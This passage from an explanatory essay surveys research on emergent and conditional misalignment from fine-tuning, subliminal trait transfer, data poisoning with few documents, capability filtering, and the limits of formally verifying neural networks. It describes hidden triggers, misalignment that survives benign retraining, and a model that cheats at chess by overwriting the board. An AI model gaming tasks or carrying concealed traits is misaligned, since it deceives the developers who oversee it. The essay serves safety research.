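Their score is the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest possible increase. For example, if fine-tuning raises the rate of deceptive answers from 50% to 70%, the score is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Average scores across eight kinds of behaviour and all the datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Some of Ministral's score may reflect reduced ability, since it also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability. Qwen's score may be low because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual design unchanged. Another weakness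 is that each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, given how different random seeds affected the image classifiers.

In this study, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the original eight questions, on average, but it raised the score for discrimination by 0.18. A developer who used only those questions would have missed the increase. Domingues and colleagues also cite experiments in which fine-tuning on individually harmless examples, such as aesthetic preferences or facts that hint at a particular person, caused broad misalignment.

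Further training can also appear to remove misalignment that remains under other conditions. Wang and colleagues report that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples. The model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but when the researchers added instructions resembling those in the coding data, it gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. Wang and colleagues' 200 examples may therefore have removed the behaviour only under the conditions of the test.

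### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

A model can also pick up a trait from data that, unlike insecure code, looks harmless to a person. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls too, although the data never mentioned them, an effect the researchers named subliminal learning. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) reported in *Beyond Owls* that the preference did not pass from teacher to student when the two came from different original models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

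This can happen in a model with only two weights, y = a·x1 + b·x2. The teacher and student both start with a = 1 and b = 1, and the teacher's weights then change to a = 1.1 and b = 1.2. The student trains only on the input (1, 1), for which the teacher's answer is 2.3. Each training step changes a and b equally, so the student ends with both at 1.15. Its answer to the unseen input (0, 1) therefore moves from 1 to 1.15, closer to the teacher's 1.2.

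If the student had started with a = 3 and b = 0, its first answer to (1, 1) would be 3, so training would lower both weights by 0.35. Its answer to (0, 1) would then fall from 0 to −0.35, away from the teacher's. The same training example can therefore affect answers to other inputs differently, depending on the starting weights.

According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves a student with the same original weights towards the teacher. Real fine-tuning takes many larger steps, so the theorem doesn't establish how much of a trait the student will acquire.

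In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs, even though those outputs seem unrelated to the trait. Often, little of the trait transfers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer occurred when they trained the student with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, but not when they fine-tuned all of the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% with no system prompt.

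More worrying traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student fine-tuned on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

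In both experiments the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which contain more information than the numbers themselves. But a student can also learn from ordinary text. A teacher trained to count letters wrote answers to unrelated questions, and fine-tuning a student on those answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. A developer may therefore need to know which model wrote a dataset as well as what the dataset contains.

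### A few bad documents in a very large collection

An attacker can also change a model's behaviour by adding documents to its training data, which is called data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant. The attacker therefore did not need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger datasets harder to poison.

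The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of documents that had to be poisoned fell by roughly that factor. An inspector who reads a random sample of 10,000 documents is therefore less likely to find a poisoned one as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. If an attack's success depends on the absolute number of bad documents, a high percentage of clean data is poor evidence of safety.

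### When removing data works

Removing training data can limit what a model does, especially if the aim is to withhold a fact. A model that has never seen a particular door code can only guess it, unless a user supplies the code or the model can look it up. Skills are harder to withhold because a model can assemble them from other material. Finding flaws in software, for example, requires reading code, understanding how computers use memory and testing guesses, all of which ordinary programming texts teach.

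In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered a model's original training text in several stages and tested the method on knowledge relevant to biological threats. They wanted a safeguard that would survive tampering. Someone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing requests, but it is harder to teach it detailed knowledge that it never had. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes careful filtering of whole documents as highly effective at suppressing capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

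Filtering information out of the training data has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in place. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), later training on an unrelated task can accidentally revive behaviour that safety training had suppressed. But a filtered model may still get the missing information through an online search tool.

Filters can also remove too much or too little. Unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents discards good data. The unwanted text that a filter misses may be enough for a model to learn a skill. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites a case in which researchers got basic French from a model with a suitable prompt, despite an effort to filter its data.

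The Chinese company Moonshot provided a larger test in October 2026, when it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
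| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning exercises while trying to preserve general programming ability. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. Much of the remaining improvement probably came from general programming ability. The comparison can't show exactly how much, because K3.1 Pro was built on K3 and started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

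### Predicting behaviour from the data

Developers would like to know what a dataset will do before they train on it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict this without any training. They ran the untrained-on examples through the original model, averaged the resulting activations, and added that average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The datasets contained hidden preferences of the owl kind. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, showing how often it named each favourite:

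| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are good. The third gets the direction right but predicts almost none of the change, and the fourth gets the direction wrong. The researchers also tried a range of strengths for adding the average and reported the best result, but a developer who didn't yet know the answer couldn't tell which strength was best. The method still did better than searching the data for keywords or asking GPT-4o to judge it, neither of which found anything, and it took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

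In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards.

Prediction is easier once the fine-tuned model exists. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how often models gave unsafe answers on the subject of their fine-tuning and on other subjects. They converted each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The converted rates lay close to a straight line:

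position on other subject = α + β × position on training subject

If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject about 54% of the time. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted five models from different families. When the researchers predicted results for a model they had left out when fitting the line, the line typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in flattery. Fine-tuning only the last three layers generally made the line for unsafe answers less steep, so less of the behaviour spread.

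These methods require a developer to name the behaviour in advance, so a developer who never asks about favourite animals won't predict a preference for pandas. Egan and colleagues try to avoid this by fine-tuning the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher. The weight changes needed for each task vary, whereas a hidden trait should alter the weights in much the same way every time. To find the consistent changes, their method divides the average change in each direction by its variance across the fine-tuned models. A direction with an average change of 10 and a variance of 100 scores 0.1, while one with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.5 scores 2.

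Exaggerating the highest-scoring direction made the model mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other things, which revealed the trait. But the method always picks some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so a person still has to work out what the direction means.

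## Does scale change the problem in degree or in kind?

Several difficulties in verifying large AI systems also arise in tiny networks and in ordinary software, so size can't have created them, though it can make them worse. If a difficulty grows only in degree, the same method still works but takes longer or proves less, whereas a change in kind means the method no longer applies, however much computing power the verifier has.

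### What size alone does

Going from 300 ReLU units to 600 raises the largest possible number of activation patterns from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰. A program's state space grows by the same factor when it goes from 300 on/off variables to 600, so this is a difference of degree. The adder's proof avoids this explosion because the circuit repeats one small part. A trained network usually has no such repetition, whatever its size.

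Some methods hardly depend on model size. A thousand passed tests put the same upper limit on the failure rate of a model of any size, and two models with the same vocabulary have the same number of possible answers of a given length. Poisoning gets harder to detect as datasets grow, because an attacker needs nearly the same number of bad documents regardless of the dataset's size, but this is a difference of degree.

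Larger models also tend to accept inputs of any length, do tasks that nobody can specify, and act instead of just answering. These three changes might be differences in kind.

### Inputs of any length

If a network has a fixed number of inputs, a verifier can in principle finish by checking every activation pattern. For transformers that accept sequences of any length and use exact arithmetic, Sälzer and colleagues proved that no method can answer every verification question. More computing power would not remove this limit, so the case for a difference in kind looks strong.

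The theorem only rules out a method that is automatic, sound and complete for every transformer of this type. Sälzer and colleagues note that incomplete methods are still possible, and the transformer verifiers they survey were already incomplete. Limiting the input length or fixing the precision makes the question decidable for a transformer of any size, so the number of weights isn't what makes it undecidable.

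This is a difference in kind, but it arose in ordinary software long before transformers. Turing's factorial program accepts any whole number, and he proved it correct even though no method can verify every program. For a transformer, however, no programmer knows which facts the calculation preserves and can write them down as an invariant.

### Tasks that nobody can specify

A chatbot has no reference for correct behavior comparable to the table that the ACAS Xu networks had to match. Wayne (2026) writes in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". Engineers can use TLA+, a language for describing how a system's state may change, to state that something is always or eventually true. For example, they can state that "at most one traffic light is ever green". "The chatbot never gives harmful advice" has the same form, but TLA+ can't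 provide a definition of "harmful".

The opposing argument is that the difficulty of specifying correct behavior depends on the task, not on the size of the model. A pedestrian detector does one narrow job, and nobody can specify that either. Even programming exercises are hard to specify correctly. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark for writing verified programs in Lean, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. Conversely, some properties of a very large model are easy to state, such as never printing a particular door code.

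Still, a general-purpose model such as a chatbot does seem different in one respect, because users choose many of its tasks after its release. The designers of a collision-avoidance system know its task before they build it. A chatbot's developers can keep adding properties to a list, but they can't write a specification for tasks they don't know about.

### From one answer to a series of actions

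VNN-COMP, the contest that Ladner and colleagues run, mostly tests networks in isolation. A network that controls a machine works in a closed loop, in which its output changes the machine's state and the new state becomes its next input. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step as:

next state = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε) × δ

Here x is the current state, F(x) is how the state would change without the controller, u(x) is the network's output and B describes how that output affects the machine. The term ε is a disturbance, such as wind, that stays within declared limits, and δ is the length of the step. The system is safe if every allowed starting state leads to the goal within a set number of steps and none leads to a forbidden state along the way.

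To prove that a system behaves as designed over many steps, a verifier calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then starts the next step from that set. The set usually includes some impossible states, which the verifier also has to follow, so the errors accumulate.

Suppose a car is up to 1 metre to either side of the centre of its lane, and a small network steers it back by half its distance each second:

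u(x) = ReLU(−0.5x) − ReLU(0.5x)

The steering u(x) equals −0.5x, so the car's distance from the centre halves every second. Interval arithmetic puts x between −1 and 1 and u(x) between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds the two ranges to get −1.5 to 1.5 for the car's position one second later. It treats position and steering as independent, so this range includes the case where a car on the far right steers further right.

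| Seconds | True greatest distance from the centre | Limit from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m | 1 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.25 m |
| 5 | 3 cm | 7.6 m |
| 10 | 1 mm | 58 m |

The limits are all valid, but after ten seconds they are too loose to rule out that the car has left the road, even though it is actually within a millimetre of the centre.

Better verifiers describe each state in terms of the starting state. In this example the new position is exactly 0.5x, so no precision is lost. Real machines follow curved equations, which a verifier has to approximate, so each step adds a small allowance for error. If the allowance is 1 cm and the car halves every deviation at each step, the total never exceeds 2 cm. If the machine doubles every deviation, as something balanced on its end might, the same allowance grows to more than 10 metres in ten steps. How fast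 the errors grow depends on both the machine and the verifier.

Akinwande and colleagues describe a trade-off between two types of tool. Tools that pass a set of states from step to step can lose too much precision, while tools that encode all the steps as one large optimisation problem can't handle large networks. Their own tool, CLIPPER, joins a copy of the network and the machine's equations for each step into a single graph. It then uses branch and bound, splitting either an undecided unit or the range of a state variable. They report significant improvements over earlier tools.

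### The ARCH-COMP contest

ARCH-COMP is an annual contest for closed-loop verifiers, among others. According to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools took part in the neural network category in 2026. They worked on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before, and the organisers deliberately don't rank the results. Four of the benchmarks give an idea of the scale:

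| Machine | Controller | Requirement | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 units | Keep a safe distance when the car ahead slows | 50 in 5 seconds |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight | 3 hidden layers of 20 units | Reach a target position and speed | 10 in 5 seconds |
| Simplified car | 1 hidden layer of 500 units | Reach a target position, direction and speed | 50 in 10 seconds |
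| Aircraft with VerticalCAS | 9 networks, each with 5 hidden layers of 20 units | Avoid a near-collision | 1 per second |

These controllers are tiny compared with the largest networks in VNN-COMP, but they run repeatedly, which makes up for some of the difference. The cruise controller has 100 units and makes 50 decisions. If the units are ReLUs, a verifier that copies the network for each decision must consider 5,000 on/off choices instead of 100.

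The proofs also start from very small regions. The simplified car starts within a square 0.05 units wide, with its direction and speed each within a range 0.01 wide. Covering a range of one unit in all four variables would take 4 million such regions (20 × 20 × 100 × 100).

The benchmark for VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, covers a whole series of instructions, which the ACAS Xu proofs did not. After each "clear of conflict", the pilot may accelerate gently upwards, gently downwards or not at all, so 20 such instructions in a row allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences. In the model, the other aircraft keeps flying level and straight.

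One of the four tools, immrax, analyses a slightly different system from the one in the benchmarks. The benchmark controllers act at fixed intervals and hold their output in between, but immrax can only model a controller that reacts continuously.

All this is a difference of degree. More steps, more variables and larger starting regions make the proofs harder, but the method still applies.

### When the environment contains files and people

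*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a closed-loop specification as a condition on the states of a "plant model", a model of the machine under control. The cart's plant model consists of four short equations. The surroundings of an AI agent that writes software and sends email for a company include files, programs, other AI agents and the staff, and nobody has equations for what a staff member will do after reading an email.

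The list of state variables isn't fixed either, because the agent can create new files. A note it saves today may change what it does next month, so 50 steps, or any other number, is an arbitrary place for a proof to stop. If some of the agent's colleagues are also AI agents, part of its environment is as hard to verify as the agent itself.

The case against a difference in kind is stronger than it first appears, because files and tools are software that follows exact rules, and engineers know how to prove things about such software. Suppose the agent can write files only through a tool that rejects any location outside one folder. An engineer can prove that the tool always rejects those locations, whatever the agent requests. The proof doesn't involve the network, so it holds for a model of any size.

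This works for harms that a tool can recognise. But the agent may still put a dangerous program in the permitted folder, and an employee may run it. How likely that is depends on the program and the employee, which a proof about the folder does not cover.

When a system acts in an environment, the verification problem changes only in degree as long as someone can write down how the environment behaves, but it changes in kind when the outcome depends on people or other learned systems. Size isn't the direct cause, since a tiny network with access to an email account would raise the same problem, although few companies would give it that access.

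### Where scale helps

Larger language models can also have stronger guarantees than smaller ones, at least for their average performance. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models whose developers divide a computing budget between model size and training data in the most efficient way, which is about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A model ten times as large therefore trains on ten times as much text.

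Counting tokens is important here. Language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so a bound that treats each document as one example works only after compression severe enough to cripple the model. Finzi and colleagues instead bound the average loss on the next token, given the text before it:

loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + compression loss

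V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and C is roughly the size of the compressed model divided by the number of training tokens. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The √(2C) term accounts for mixing some random guessing into the predictions, which limits the loss on any single token. The last term is the accuracy lost by storing each weight in only a few bits.

In their example, V is 50,000 and each weight takes 3 bits, which makes C about 1/9. The added terms come to 1.8. With a training loss of about 2, the loss on new tokens is therefore at most about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of 14% every time, and a loss of 3.8 is equivalent to giving it 2%.

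They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but left out the largest because it didn't compress properly. Two of the bound's terms shrank with scale, as larger models lost less from compression and their loss varied less. By the fitted formula, Σ falls from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion. But the two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), add up to about 2.0 at 4 bits per weight, whatever the size of the model.

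Those terms can shrink too if C counts the information a model has absorbed instead of its bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues estimated this information by adding up how much better the finished model predicts each token than it did when the token first appeared in training. The total grew roughly with the square root of model size. A model with four times the parameters and four times the data would therefore absorb only twice the information, or half as much per token. For the Pythia models, this version of the bound is looser than the one based on bits per weight, but their curves suggest it would become tighter at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

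This is good evidence that size doesn't make every guarantee worse. The bound is much less useful for safety, because it covers predictions about text like the training data, not text the model writes itself. In the example, it also applies to a version of the model that gives about 10% of its probability to random guessing, which nobody would deploy.

Rare failures barely affect the average loss. Suppose that on one token in a million, the model's probability for the right token drops from 50% to one in a million. The average loss rises by about 0.000013, which is negligible compared with the bound's slack of 1.8.

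### Understanding a network can shorten the proof

The adder's proof is short because people understand how an adder works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use an understanding of how trained networks work to write short proofs about them. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

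The researchers then worked out from the weights how the models do it. A model pays about 3.4 times more attention to a number for each increase of 1, then copies whatever has its attention. So 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49, and 16 billion times as much as 31. They used this to prove lower limits on the models' accuracy:

| Proof | Calculations needed | Average accuracy proved |
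|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the parts of the model separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on the way attention averages its inputs. For example, a model must be right on the list 50, 20, 7, 31 if it is right on every list that has 50 as its largest number, ends in 31 and contains at most one other value, either 20 or 7. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers.

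Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of possible inputs by 64, but the work for the second proof grows only with the square of the list's length. So the work of verifying a trained network need not grow exponentially, if someone can figure out how the network computes its output.

The shorter proofs guarantee less because they simplify the model, and a valid proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the simplification leaves out. The guarantee also depends heavily on the details of the proof. Without one technique for combining two parts of the calculation more carefully, the third proof guarantees only 35%.

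These errors also build up from one part of a network to the next, much as they do from one step to the next in a closed loop. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, or tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that can't rule out matching signs must allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and suggest that researchers may have to settle for arguments about what typically happens.

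*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers on compact proofs, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, but it focuses on using the proofs to judge how accurate and simple an explanation is. Gross and colleagues left larger models with more kinds of layer to future work. The task they gave their one-layer models, finding the largest of four numbers, was also easy to specify because everybody agrees on the right answer.

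### Can AI-written proofs move the limit?

AI has made proofs much easier to find, but that doesn't supply a missing specification. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. AI can help there too, as the audit of CLEVER shows. But an auditor of programming exercises can check each specification against a clear task, while a definition of harmful advice has nothing as clear to be checked against.

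AI cannot find a short proof where none exists. Smith reported that Claude's proofs about open-source libraries run to about 180 million lines. At one line per activation pattern, that would be enough for a network with only 27 ReLU units. Verifiers do much better by handling many patterns at once, but most computer scientists believe that some networks have true properties with no short proof.

AI might help most by finding explanations of how a network works. People had to work out how Gross and colleagues' models pick the largest number before they could shorten the proof, and doing this by hand for a large network looks hopeless. An AI could try many explanations, and a proof checker would reject any invalid proof based on them. Nobody knows how much of a large network has an explanation short enough to help.
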